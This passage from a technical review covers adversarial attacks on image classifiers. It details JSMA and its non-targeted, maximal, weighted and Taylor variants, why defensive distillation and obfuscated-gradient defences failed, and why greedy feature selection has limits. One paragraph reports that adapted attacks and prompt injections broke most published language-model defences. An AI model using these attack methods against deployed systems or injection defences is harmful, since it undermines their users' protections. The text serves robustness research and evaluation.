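The same weakness reappeared in later defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

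Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, two of which fit defensive distillation. An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, but Wiyatno and Xu's unlimited -F attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time on MNIST. Attacks without access to a network's internals should do no better than attacks with access, but images transferred from an ordinary network fooled distilled networks that JSMA-F and the fast gradient sign method could not fool.

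Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, showed a similar sign in its designers' results. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones marking the thresholds the value exceeds, which leaves no useful derivative. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under direct attack but only 67% on adversarial images made using another network. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% by computing derivatives from a smooth approximation of the thresholds.

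Plain adversarial training held up better. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.031, another group's adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of hidden gradients. This is evidence against Katzir and Elovici's broader conclusion that blocking targeted attacks would require making a network unable to learn. The network had learned, and it still withstood many non-targeted attacks, which are easier to carry out than targeted ones.

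### Testing defences with adapted attacks

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. The modified JSMA fits this definition. It took only a few changes to a known attack, so the original evaluation could have included something similar.

*Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reflects the current view that defensive distillation is not a reliable defence on its own. It still describes the method as giving insight into the value of smooth decision boundaries. However, the apparent smoothness came largely from saturation.

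High-temperature training can still look like a defence when researchers test it with an unsuitable attack. Xuan and colleagues, who do not cite the 2016 defence, tested an image transformer on CIFAR-10. Under projected gradient descent, its accuracy rose from 0% at T = 1 to 97.87% at T = 100, only 0.2 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy rose only from 31.69% to 38.26%. Their convolutional network showed the same pattern. Projected gradient descent left the logits of high-temperature networks almost unchanged. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but vanishing gradients would have the same effect.

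Defences for language models have also failed against attacks adapted to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adapted prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. On one small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adapted attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

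Some evaluations now make adapted attacks the main test. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests a classifier defence with two adapted attacks and uses the more successful one as its main result. This is stricter than the 2016 test of distillation, but it gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because a third attack might do better. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which aims to automate the search for such attacks, measures how well language models can write code that breaks published defences for image classifiers.

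## Dropping the fixed target and the fixed direction

The 2015 attack requires the attacker to choose in advance which wrong class to aim for and whether to raise or lower features. Both choices affect how many pixels the attack has to change. Wiyatno and Xu removed the first choice in their non-targeted JSMA variant and both choices in their maximal JSMA variant.

### Lowering the true class

Non-targeted JSMA lowers the true class instead of raising a chosen wrong one, and it does so by swapping the two saliency maps. The decreasing map finds features whose reduction would raise a class. Increasing the same features should therefore lower that class. An attacker who wants to add ink applies the decreasing map to the true class, and one who wants to erase ink applies the increasing map. The version that adds ink works as follows:

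1. For every pair of features in the search set, compute α for the true class and β for all the other classes together.
2. Among pairs with α < 0 and β > 0, choose the one with the highest −αβ.
3. Increase both features by θ, and drop any that reach the end of their range.
4. Stop if the network no longer outputs the true class. Otherwise repeat.

When the outputs are probabilities, β = −α, so this ranks features by how fast each one lowers the true class's probability. The fast gradient sign method uses the same derivatives, apart from a factor that is equal for all pixels.

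### Searching every class in both directions

Maximal JSMA treats every class as a candidate in every round, including the true one:

1. For every pair of features and every class c, compute α, β and −αβ.
2. Choose the pair and class with the highest −αβ. If no score is positive, stop.
3. If c is a wrong class, move both features in the direction that raises it. If c is the true class, move them in the direction that lowers it.
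4. Drop a feature if it has reached 0 or 1, or if this step reversed its previous one.
5. Stop if the network no longer outputs the true class. Otherwise repeat.

The sign of α determines the direction, so the two directions do not need separate scores. The history in step 4 keeps a feature from moving back and forth indefinitely by removing it from the search set after one reversal. With full steps the history has no effect, because every feature that moves saturates and leaves the search set anyway.

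On MNIST, the published pseudocode can select a pixel to darken that is already blank. The pixel stays at 0 and then leaves the search set, so the attack can never brighten it later. Combey and colleagues' pseudocode for a later version starts by excluding every feature at either end of its range. That avoids steps that change nothing, but on a digit it would also exclude the whole blank background.

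### One round by hand

Suppose a classifier has three classes, A, B and C, and three features. The image belongs to class A. The Jacobian of the probabilities is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true class) | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Each column adds up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. For each pair, α is the sum of the derivatives, and since β = −α, the score is α².

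| Pair | α for A | α for B | α for C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.04 (C) |
| x₁ and x₃ | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 (C) |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.36 (A) |

The attack selects the highest-scoring combination, the pair x₂ and x₃ with class A. Since A is the true class and α is positive, the attack lowers both features. With full steps, an image at (0.2, 0.9, 0.6) becomes (0.2, 0, 0). The non-targeted attack that only increases features would have to choose x₁ and x₃, the only pair with a negative α for A, which has a score of 0.01.

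The attack still moves both features of a pair in the same direction, so it misses a faster option in this example. Raising x₁ while lowering x₂ would reduce A at a combined rate of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the chosen pair. When x₁ and x₂ move in the same direction, their effects on A nearly cancel, and the pair scores only 0.01 for that class.

With probabilities, maximal JSMA probably does in many rounds what a non-targeted attack with a free choice of direction would do, even though it also searches over classes. The probabilities sum to one, so whatever the true class loses, the wrong classes gain between them. The true class therefore has an α at least as large in magnitude as any wrong class's, unless the change raises some wrong classes and lowers others.

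### Results on ordinary networks

Wiyatno and Xu tested the variants on undefended networks with accuracies of 99.53% on MNIST, 92.38% on Fashion-MNIST and 84.53% on CIFAR-10. They used the same set-up as in their comparison of -F and -Z, and computed all scores from probabilities. Every attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, so the variants differed in the number of features changed and the Euclidean length of the change.

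| Attack | MNIST features | MNIST length | Fashion-MNIST features | Fashion-MNIST length | CIFAR-10 features | CIFAR-10 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, increasing | 16.9 | 3.26 | 17.0 | 3.17 | 15.0 | 2.24 |
| Targeted, decreasing | 18.5 | 3.30 | 31.1 | 2.89 | 16.6 | 1.59 |
| Non-targeted, increasing | 17.6 | 3.35 | 18.8 | 3.27 | 17.5 | 2.36 |
| Non-targeted, decreasing | 19.7 | 3.44 | 33.2 | 2.99 | 19.6 | 1.68 |
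| Maximal | 14.9 | 3.04 | 18.7 | 3.42 | 17.4 | 2.16 |

The non-targeted attack changed more features than the targeted one, even though its task is easier. The targeted figures again count only the easiest target for each image, so the comparison is between the best of nine targeted attacks and a single non-targeted run. Wiyatno and Xu describe the difference as a minor inefficiency of the non-targeted version, but an attacker would have to run all nine targeted attacks to obtain the lower figure.

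The gap is also smaller than the "one or two more iterations" that Wiyatno and Xu report. It ranges from 0.7 to 3.0 features, and each iteration changes two features, so the gap is at most one and a half iterations.

Maximal JSMA clearly changed the fewest features only on MNIST. On the other two datasets, it did about as well as the non-targeted increasing attack and slightly worse than the targeted one. A wider search does not always help, because the feature pair with the steepest slope at the current step may not lead to the shortest attack, and because changing a feature with a steep slope has little effect if the feature is already near its limit.

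The 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues reaches the opposite conclusion, that the non-targeted version is much faster than even the fastest targeted attack. It repeats the non-targeted and maximal results exactly, but its figures for the increasing targeted attack are at least twice as high on all three datasets. Both papers report counting only the easiest target, and the review does not explain why these figures changed.

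The 2018 figures are more credible because Carlini and Wagner's measurement on MNIST agrees with them. The review also reports that the easiest target on Fashion-MNIST requires 93 changes, which would be strange when a non-targeted attack reaches some wrong class with 19. The review's averages may include harder targets.

### Logits and the choice of class

With logits, the attacks changed far fewer features when the target was dropped. On the MNIST network distilled at T = 1, the targeted attack changed 52.0 features, the increasing non-targeted attack 20.0, and the maximal attack 15.3. On CIFAR-10, they changed 42.2, 22.6, and 25.7, respectively.

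A likely reason is that the non-targeted score gives the true class more weight. The true class is alpha, a factor by itself, whereas in the targeted -Z score it is only one of the nine classes in beta.

The maximal -Z attack brings back some of the problem. If S is the sum of all the logit derivatives for a pair, then β = S − α, and the score for a class is

−αβ = α² − Sα

This expression does not depend on how probable the class is, so the attack can raise a class that is far from being predicted in one round and then choose a different class in the next. This rarely happens when the attack uses probabilities, because an improbable class has tiny derivatives.

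### Smaller steps

Wiyatno and Xu repeated the tests with steps of 0.1 and a cap of 0.5 on how far any feature could move from its original value.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST features | MNIST length | Fashion-MNIST features | Fashion-MNIST length | CIFAR-10 features | CIFAR-10 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, increasing | 100% | 41.6 | 1.95 | 30.4 | 0.61 | 23.6 | 0.60 |
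| Targeted, decreasing | 80.3% | 44.7 | 2.24 | 48.5 | 1.16 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Non-targeted, increasing | 99.9% | 36.5 | 1.93 | 32.5 | 0.64 | 26.3 | 0.63 |
| Non-targeted, decreasing | 54.2% | 34.6 | 1.98 | 48.6 | 1.15 | 24.9 | 0.59 |
| Maximal | 98.2% | 31.5 | 1.71 | 30.3 | 0.60 | 23.3 | 0.54 |

The trade-off seen earlier for the maximal attack on MNIST held for every attack and dataset, and was much better on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. For the increasing targeted attack on Fashion-MNIST, the number of features rose 1.8-fold while the length fell more than 5-fold. A length of 0.61 spread over 30.4 features is about 0.11 per feature, or roughly one step each. The same calculation for MNIST gives about 0.3, or three steps.

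The cap hurt the decreasing attacks on MNIST, probably because a fully inked pixel could fade only to 0.5 and strokes could not disappear. Success rates on the other two datasets stayed at 94.5% or higher.

Small steps suit an evaluator who cares about the total size of a change, or who wants the altered image to look like the original. But an attack designed to minimise the length of the change may do better. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reached a randomly chosen target class with a change of length 0.33, compared with 0.54 for maximal JSMA, which had the easier task of reaching any wrong class.

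Small steps are unsuited to an L0 attack when each feature takes separate effort to alter, as when an attacker must tamper with separate sensors. Altering thirty features slightly is then worse for the attacker than altering seventeen by a large amount. Small steps also don't work for yes/no features, which can't change by 0.1.

When θ is small, the loop could choose the same pair of features forever without being able to change them, because the pseudocode drops features only at 0 or 1 and keeps those that reach the cap in the search set. The 2019 review mentions changing the rule to drop features at the cap. However, the review's formula for the maximum number of rounds divides by 1/θ, rounded up, even though smaller steps require more rounds. For MNIST with a 14.5% limit and θ = 0.1, it allows only 5 rounds. Multiplying instead would allow 568, enough to take 112 blank pixels to full ink.

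### What the wider search costs

A round of maximal JSMA on a digit scores 306,936 pixel pairs for each of ten classes, or about 3.07 million pair-class combinations. It also requires each class's derivatives separately, so two backward passes per round are not enough.

With probabilities, the attack again doesn't need to search over pairs. For each class, the best pair is either the two features with the highest derivatives or the two with the lowest. The attack still has to compute the Jacobian, but it can then find these features in one pass.

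Non-targeted JSMA takes less computation than the original when the attacker does not care which error results. It runs once per image, whereas the original must attack each wrong class separately to find the easiest target. When non-targeted JSMA uses probabilities, each round needs one backward pass.

### Later tests

Combey and colleagues found no public code for the two variants, so they wrote their own. They attacked 1,000 images of German traffic signs from 43 classes, allowing changes to up to 3.7% of the features. Non-targeted JSMA succeeded on 91.35% of the images and changed 20.66 features on average. Maximal JSMA succeeded on 98.44% and changed 18.99, but took about twice as long. Maximal JSMA's wider search therefore had a clear advantage when changes were limited. The 2018 tests had no such limit and could not have shown this advantage, because nearly every attack succeeded.

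The advantage disappeared in attacks on a network whose internals are hidden. Combey and colleagues trained a substitute network to imitate the hidden one, attacked the substitute, and gave the altered images to the hidden network. They changed a fixed share of the features instead of stopping at the substitute's first error, because images that barely fool a substitute often fail to fool the hidden network. With 5% of features changed and scores computed from probabilities, maximal JSMA fooled the substitute every time but fooled the hidden network only 72.3% of the time. Non-targeted JSMA fooled the substitute 98.5% of the time and the hidden network 76.3% of the time.

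Even on the substitute, the logit version of maximal JSMA succeeded only 37.0% of the time with 1% of features changed, against 65.9% for the non-targeted logit version. Combey and colleagues do not explain this, but it would make sense if the attack wastes rounds on improbable classes, since a 43-class problem has many more of them than a ten-class one.

Gao and colleagues used non-targeted JSMA as their baseline in 2025. Changing eight pixels at random succeeded on 7.55% of CIFAR-10 images, about a sixth of the baseline's rate. Trying several candidate classes can raise the success rate even when any misclassification counts as success. The success rate of their own attack, FastJSMA, rose from 35.2% with one candidate class to 44.7% with ten, while the time per image rose from 314 to 417 microseconds.

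They also ran FastJSMA with each of its two gradients alone, and concluded that lowering the current class matters more than raising the others. The test does not separate the two effects, because both gradients lower the current class. The better one, at 35.75%, also raises a single chosen class, while the worse one, at 30.66%, raises all the others at once. The result could equally mean that raising one alternative works better than raising all of them.

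Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) use the name "Maximal JSMA" in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, but they may not mean this algorithm. They cite the 2015 attack and describe a search for the single best pixel. They ran the version in Foolbox, a library of attacks, without a fixed target and collected 1,000 successful examples on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Morimoto and colleagues tried to recover the original label by attacking each adversarial image again, lowering the network's confidence in the wrong class until the label changed. The new label was correct for 98.7% to 99.9% of the JSMA images, depending on the dataset and the second attack. An attack that stops at the first error tends to leave the image just across the boundary from its true class, where a small change can restore the correct label. The researchers expect images farther from the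 boundary to be harder to correct, so an attacker could resist this defence by continuing after the first error, but would have to change more features.

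## Weighting the score by probability and remaining room

In November 2020, Combey and colleagues published two refinements of JSMA that change only the saliency score. Weighted JSMA multiplies each non-target class's derivative by that class's current probability. Taylor JSMA also accounts for how much each feature can still change. In targeted attacks on MNIST, the original attack succeeded 87% of the time, Weighted JSMA 97% and Taylor JSMA 99%.

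### Effort spent on impossible classes

When JSMA uses logits, every non-target class counts equally in beta. Combey and colleagues give the example of an image whose first three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and the rest have zero. The attacker wants class 2. JSMA scores a pixel higher for lowering the logits of classes whose probability is already zero, which achieves nothing. It also gives class 3 as much weight as class 1, although class 1 has fifty times as much probability to lose.

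Carlini and Wagner had described the same flaw in 2016 and responded by switching to probabilities. Combey and colleagues kept the logits and weighted them.

The weights come from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

A feature can make this large by raising the target's logit or by lowering the others, and each of the others counts in proportion to its probability. Weighted JSMA takes its alpha and beta from the two terms:

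αᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

Sᵢ = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0

Sᵢ = αᵢ × |βᵢ| otherwise

Only beta differs from the 2015 score. The factor 1 − Fₜ is the same for every feature, so leaving it out of a product does not change their ranking. Like the original, the attack works best with pairs of features.

With the weighting, a positive alpha and a negative beta guarantee that slightly increasing the pixel raises the target's probability at the current image. In the earlier example, the logit score accepted a pixel that made "8" less likely. That pixel has a weighted beta of about +2.5, so it now scores zero.

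### Allowing for the room left

A steep slope is of little use if the feature is almost at its maximum. Suppose two pixels have slopes of 3 and 2, but the first is already at 0.9 and the second is at 0. Raising the first to the maximum of 1 changes it by 0.1, for a predicted effect of 0.3, while raising the second to 1 has a predicted effect of 2. If we rank by slope alone, we choose the first pixel and get less than a sixth of the effect predicted for the second.

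Taylor JSMA therefore multiplies each derivative by the remaining room, 1 − xᵢ:

αᵢ = (1 − xᵢ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = (1 − xᵢ) Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

The name refers to Taylor's approximation, which estimates a change as slope times distance. The remaining room appears in both factors of the score, so a single pixel at half brightness keeps a quarter of its weighted score. An attack that lowers features uses xᵢ as the room instead.

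The correction makes sense only if the attack moves each chosen feature to its maximum. With steps of 0.1, both pixels in the example would move by 0.1, with predicted effects of 0.3 and 0.2, so the plain ranking would be right. Even with full steps, the prediction assumes that the slope stays constant up to the maximum.

### How much of this is new

JSMA-F ranks features in the same order as the log derivative above, so it already applies the same class weights as the attacks by Combey and colleagues. The one-pixel rule that Carlini and Wagner used against defensive distillation applies them too. Combey and colleagues write, however, that nobody had previously noticed the log-softmax reasoning behind their attacks.

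Weighted JSMA multiplies alpha and beta, whereas the derivative subtracts beta from alpha (apart from the factor 1 − Fₜ). The table shows the effect this can have in Combey and colleagues' example, assuming ten classes and three invented pixels.

| Pixel | Effect on the logits | Original score | Weighted score | Derivative of log F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Class 2 up at rate 1, class 1 down at rate 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.01 |
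| B | Class 2 up at rate 1, seven impossible classes down at rate 1 each | 7 | 0 | 0.51 |
| C | Class 2 up at rate 3, class 1 down at rate 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.63 |

Each score selects a different pixel. The original selects B because of its effect on classes that don't matter. Weighted JSMA avoids that mistake but ranks A above C, although C raises the target's probability faster, because a product is higher for pixels that both raise the target's logit and lower the others. Weighted JSMA would also reject a pixel that raised the target's logit at rate 5 and class 1's at rate 1, although changing that pixel would clearly help the target.

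Weighted JSMA is also still sensitive to changes that leave every probability the same. If all ten logits rise together at rate s, its beta shifts by (1 − Fₜ)s, which is much less than the 9s shift in the original JSMA but not zero.

With its product of logit derivatives, Targeted Weighted JSMA should work on defensively distilled networks, where JSMA-F fails. These networks give the current class a probability of almost exactly 1, so the weighted beta is close to the derivative of that class's logit and does not round to zero. Combey and colleagues did not test the attack on distilled networks.

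The most informative comparison would be between Weighted JSMA and targeted JSMA-F on the same network, but Combey and colleagues used the logit version as their targeted baseline. Earlier comparisons of logits and probabilities are inconclusive, because probabilities did much better in Wiyatno and Xu's tests but worse in Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 test. The targeted results below therefore show that weighting improves on the logit score, but not that it improves on JSMA-F.

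### Targeted results

Combey and colleagues tested all three attacks on an MNIST network with a test accuracy of 99.49% and a CIFAR-10 network with 83.81%. They attacked only correctly classified images, targeted each of the nine other classes, and saturated every chosen feature. They let the attacks change at most 14.5% of the features on MNIST and 3.7% on CIFAR-10, which in both cases allows 56 rounds, or 112 features. The table gives the results for test images.

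| | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST success | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST features changed | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10 success | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10 features changed | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

Results on training images were similar. The experiment covered more than 790,000 image-target pairs, so chance cannot explain the differences, but it used only one network for each dataset.

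The averages include only successful attacks, which favors the original JSMA because it fails on more of the hard cases. If every failure counts as 112 changed features, the MNIST averages become about 53 for JSMA, 40 for Weighted and 37 for Taylor. The gap between JSMA and Taylor then grows from 9 features to about 17.

Most of the improvement came from the probability weights. Accounting for remaining room added less than two percentage points on MNIST, which is unsurprising because most MNIST pixels are blank and have the same amount of room. The extra gain was also only about two points on CIFAR-10, where the correction might have helped more because photographs contain many more intermediate values.

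Weighted JSMA often needed fewer rounds than Taylor JSMA, and the original JSMA sometimes outperformed both. On MNIST, the newer attacks changed an average of fewer than 10 extra features on images where the original did better, while the original changed more than 17 extra on images where it did worse.

### JSMA's success depends on the network

The original JSMA's 87.34% success rate is well below the 97.10% that Papernot and colleagues reported in 2015 with the same limit. Combey and colleagues attribute the difference to their more accurate network. To check this, they trained a less accurate one, with 98.94% test accuracy, and attacked the first 1,000 test images. JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time, and both newer attacks more than 99.5%.

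The check shows that the same attack can work much better against one network than another, but it is less clear that accuracy is the reason. The 2015 network classified 99.41% of test images correctly, only 0.08 percentage points less than the main 2020 network. The gap was larger on training images, with 98.93% for the 2015 network and 99.98% for the 2020 network, so how closely a network fits its training data may matter more than how well it classifies new images.

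The choice of network also affects how useful the refinements appear. Weighted JSMA gained almost ten points over the original on the stronger network but about three on the weaker one, because the original attack left little room for improvement there. A success rate for JSMA therefore means little without a comparison attack on the same network.

### Attacks on traffic signs

For attacks that accept any wrong class, Combey and colleagues applied the new scores to the two variants by Wiyatno and Xu. Non-targeted Weighted JSMA selects features that lower the true class's logit and raise the others, weighted by their probabilities. The Taylor version also accounts for the remaining room. The maximal version computes the weighted score for every class and both directions, then takes the best. Combey and colleagues did not test a maximal Taylor attack, because the room depends on the direction,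 which would have complicated the code.

They ran the other new attacks in the traffic-sign test described earlier, on a network that was 95.83% accurate on test images. The table includes the unweighted attacks for comparison.

| Attack | Success | Features changed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 s |
| Non-targeted Weighted | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 s |
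| Non-targeted Taylor | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 s |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 s |
| Maximal Weighted | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 s |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 s |

Maximal Weighted JSMA had the highest success rate and changed only about two more features than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took three days. Non-targeted Taylor JSMA was a compromise that took about a tenth as long as the maximal attack.

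The weights cannot explain all of the speed-up in the non-targeted attacks. If failed attempts used all 56 rounds, non-targeted JSMA took about 14 rounds per image and the weighted version about 11. That would make the weighted version about 1.3 times as fast, since the extra multiplications take negligible time. The reported times differ by a factor of 4.7, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the code.

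### Transfer to a hidden network

The tests with a substitute network, described earlier for the unweighted attacks, come closest to the missing comparison. They include non-targeted attacks using both logits and probabilities. The table shows how often each attack fooled the substitute and how often the same images fooled the hidden network.

| Attack | Substitute, 1% of features changed | Hidden network, 1% | Substitute, 5% | Hidden network, 5% |
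|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, unweighted | 65.9% | 43.0% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Logits, Weighted | 75.4% | 46.5% | 98.7% | 73.6% |
| Logits, Taylor | 78.6% | 48.2% | 99.9% | 77.9% |
| Probabilities, unweighted | 75.3% | 48.1% | 98.5% | 76.3% |
| Probabilities, Weighted | 77.1% | 44.8% | 99.0% | 71.1% |
| Probabilities, Taylor | 80.1% | 50.3% | 100% | 77.2% |

On the substitute, weighted logits and unweighted probabilities performed within about one percentage point of each other at all five levels of change, from 1% to 5%. On the hidden network, unweighted probabilities did better at every level, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This suggests that the benefit of Weighted JSMA comes from the class weights already present in the probability derivative, not from the product. The evidence is indirect because these attacks had no fixed target.

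Adding probability weights to the version of JSMA that uses probabilities made its images transfer less well. The derivatives of the probabilities already include the weights, so this version applies them twice and concentrates on the substitute's most likely alternative classes, which may differ from the hidden network's. Taylor JSMA, which accounts for how much each pixel can still change, did better than either at every level, so accounting for remaining room is the more clearly useful addition.

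The weights did little for the maximal attack with logits. At 1% of features, its success on the substitute rose from 37.0% to 40.7%, but at 5% it fell from 83.5% to 79.5%. This is probably because the weights apply only to the classes in beta. The class the attack is meant to raise is in alpha, which has no weight, so the search can still select a very improbable class.

### Retraining on the new examples

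Combey and colleagues also tested whether examples from the stronger attacks make better training data. For each of the three attacks, they added 20,000 of its adversarial digits to the MNIST training set and trained a new network. Each network classified about 99.3% of ordinary test images correctly. They then ran new attacks against all three networks.

| Source of the added digits | JSMA success | Weighted success | Taylor success |
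|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 77.94% | 84.79% | 85.08% |
| Weighted JSMA | 77.61% | 90.05% | 92.01% |
| Taylor JSMA | 76.42% | 86.18% | 87.36% |

All three networks were harder to attack than the original, but training on examples from the stronger attacks did not give a better defence. The most successful attack matters most to a defender, and the network trained on ordinary JSMA examples limited it to a success rate of 85.08%, the lowest of the three. Combey and colleagues instead say that training on Weighted and Taylor examples gives the best performance. With only one network trained on each source of examples, differences between training runs could explain the ranking.

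Retraining also forced the attacks to change more features. Combey and colleagues report an increase of about 26%, which is roughly right for the original JSMA. For Taylor JSMA, the average rose by about half, from 35.50 to between 52 and 55, and it lost much of its advantage over the original in the number of features changed.

### The comparison with Carlini and Wagner

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack still changes fewer features than Taylor JSMA. Combey and colleagues ran it on the first 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, where it succeeded 99.89% of the time and changed 24.97 features on average, about a third fewer. The comparison is approximate because the Taylor average comes from the full test set.

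The attack took an hour and a half to make nine adversarial images, one for each target. Weighted and Taylor JSMA took 100 seconds, making them at least 54 times faster, and 25 seconds when they processed the nine images together.

That ratio depends on the implementations as well as the algorithms. Carlini and Wagner had measured a gap of only 2 to 10 times against their optimised JSMA, and reported that no attack took more than a few minutes per instance. In the 2020 test, their attack averaged ten minutes. The speed advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

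Combey and colleagues also compared non-targeted Taylor JSMA to the fast gradient sign method, placing no limit on the changes Taylor JSMA could make. Taylor JSMA always succeeded, while the fast gradient sign method succeeded 93.2% of the time on MNIST, 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and 99.5% on traffic signs. They report that Taylor JSMA also made smaller changes, measured by Euclidean length, but on CIFAR-10 its average was larger, at 2.93 against 2.74.

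### Later refinements

A follow-up from some of the same researchers kept the allowance for room and dropped the product. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, choose the single feature with the highest value of

(1 − xᵢ) ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

The score is the predicted gain in the target's probability from saturating the feature. It includes the class weights but doesn't require alpha and beta to have particular signs. The attack then tries several random step sizes instead of always using the largest.

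Césaire and colleagues show one ImageNet photograph on which single-feature versions of JSMA, Weighted JSMA and Taylor JSMA made no progress in more than 3,000 rounds. Their attack, which could also lower features, succeeded in fewer than 400. They attribute the failures to the JSMA variants' fixed full-size steps, but their attack also uses a different score, so the example doesn't show which change mattered.

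Other later attacks simplified the score further. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) extends JSMA and its maximal variant from pixels to square blocks of an image, and ranks the blocks by the size of their gradients. It then chooses the new pixel values with further gradient steps, so it doesn't need to predict the effect of a full jump in pixel value.

FastJSMA, the 2025 attack by Gao and colleagues, replaces the probability weights with a fixed weight. It multiplies the gradient that mainly lowers the current class by the number of classes before adding the other gradient. This captures part of the idea behind Weighted JSMA, since the current class usually has most of the probability, but the weight does not adjust as the probabilities change. Weighted JSMA improves the ranking of pairs without reducing their number, and Gao and colleagues found that, like the original,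 it ran out of memory on ImageNet.

The 2015 score also remains in use without either refinement, for example in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025).

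## When choosing one feature at a time is good enough

A better score improves each choice JSMA makes, but the attack still fixes that choice before evaluating the next. Choosing one feature at a time finds the smallest possible set of features if their effects add up, but if some features help only in combination, the set it finds can be arbitrarily larger than necessary.

### Sorting is optimal for a linear two-class model

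Take a classifier with two classes that computes a weighted sum of the features and outputs the target class when the sum is positive:

s(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Each feature runs from 0 to 1, so the most that feature i can add to s is its slope times its available room:

gᵢ = wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) if wᵢ > 0

gᵢ = |wᵢ|xᵢ if wᵢ < 0

The attacker sorts the features by g, largest first, and saturates them in that order until s is positive. No successful attack can use fewer features. If this attack needs k features, then the k − 1 largest gains were not enough, and no other set of k − 1 features has a larger total gain.

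Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the same rule for yes/no features, where the only possible change is a full flip. They also prove that the problem becomes NP-complete for networks with even a few layers of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise.

JSMA does not quite follow the optimal rule even on a linear classifier. The 2015 score leaves out the available room, and Taylor JSMA includes it twice, once in alpha and once in beta. Césaire and colleagues' later rule multiplies the derivative of the target's probability by the room, which is optimal here for an attacker who only increases features. With two classes, the derivative is wᵢ times a factor shared by all features.

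With more than two classes, sorting still solves the non-targeted problem. The attacker sorts once for each wrong class and keeps the result that changes the fewest features. A targeted attack is harder because the target must score higher than every other class at once. Suppose six classes score slightly higher than the target. Changing feature A would put the target ahead of classes 1, 2, 4 and 5, feature B ahead of 1, 2 and 3, and feature C ahead of 4, 5 and 6. A greedy attacker who tries to pass the most classes at each step starts with A and then still needs both B and C, although B and C alone would have been enough. Greedy selection can therefore miss the smallest set of features on a ten-class linear classifier, even when the features don't interact.

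### When two features work only together

Interactions between features cause a more serious failure. Suppose the attacker needs a gain of 1.5 and can choose from three features. Features 1 and 2 each add 0.5 alone but 2.0 together, and feature 3 always adds 0.6.

| Features changed | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 0.5 |
| 3 alone | 0.6 |
| 3 with either 1 or 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 |
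| All three | 2.6 |

Greedy selection takes feature 3 first, then feature 1 or 2, but this reaches only 1.1, which is too low. So it has to take all three, even though features 1 and 2 would have been enough.

JSMA scores each pair by adding the two features' separate slopes, so it predicts a change of 1.0 for features 1 and 2, and 1.1 for feature 3 paired with either of them. A search that changed both features together and measured the result would find the right pair.

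A single ReLU unit is enough to produce these numbers, if all three features start at 0:

gain = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.6x₃ + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Greedy selection can change arbitrarily many more features than necessary. If features 1 and 2 gain nothing alone, and we replace feature 3 with 150 features that add 0.01 each, greedy selection changes all 150, although changing features 1 and 2 together would be enough.

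### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Greedy selection has a guarantee if the gains show diminishing returns, meaning that a feature never adds more to a set of changes than it would to a smaller set contained in it. This property is called submodularity. The example above violates it because feature 2 adds 0.5 at the start but 1.5 after feature 1.

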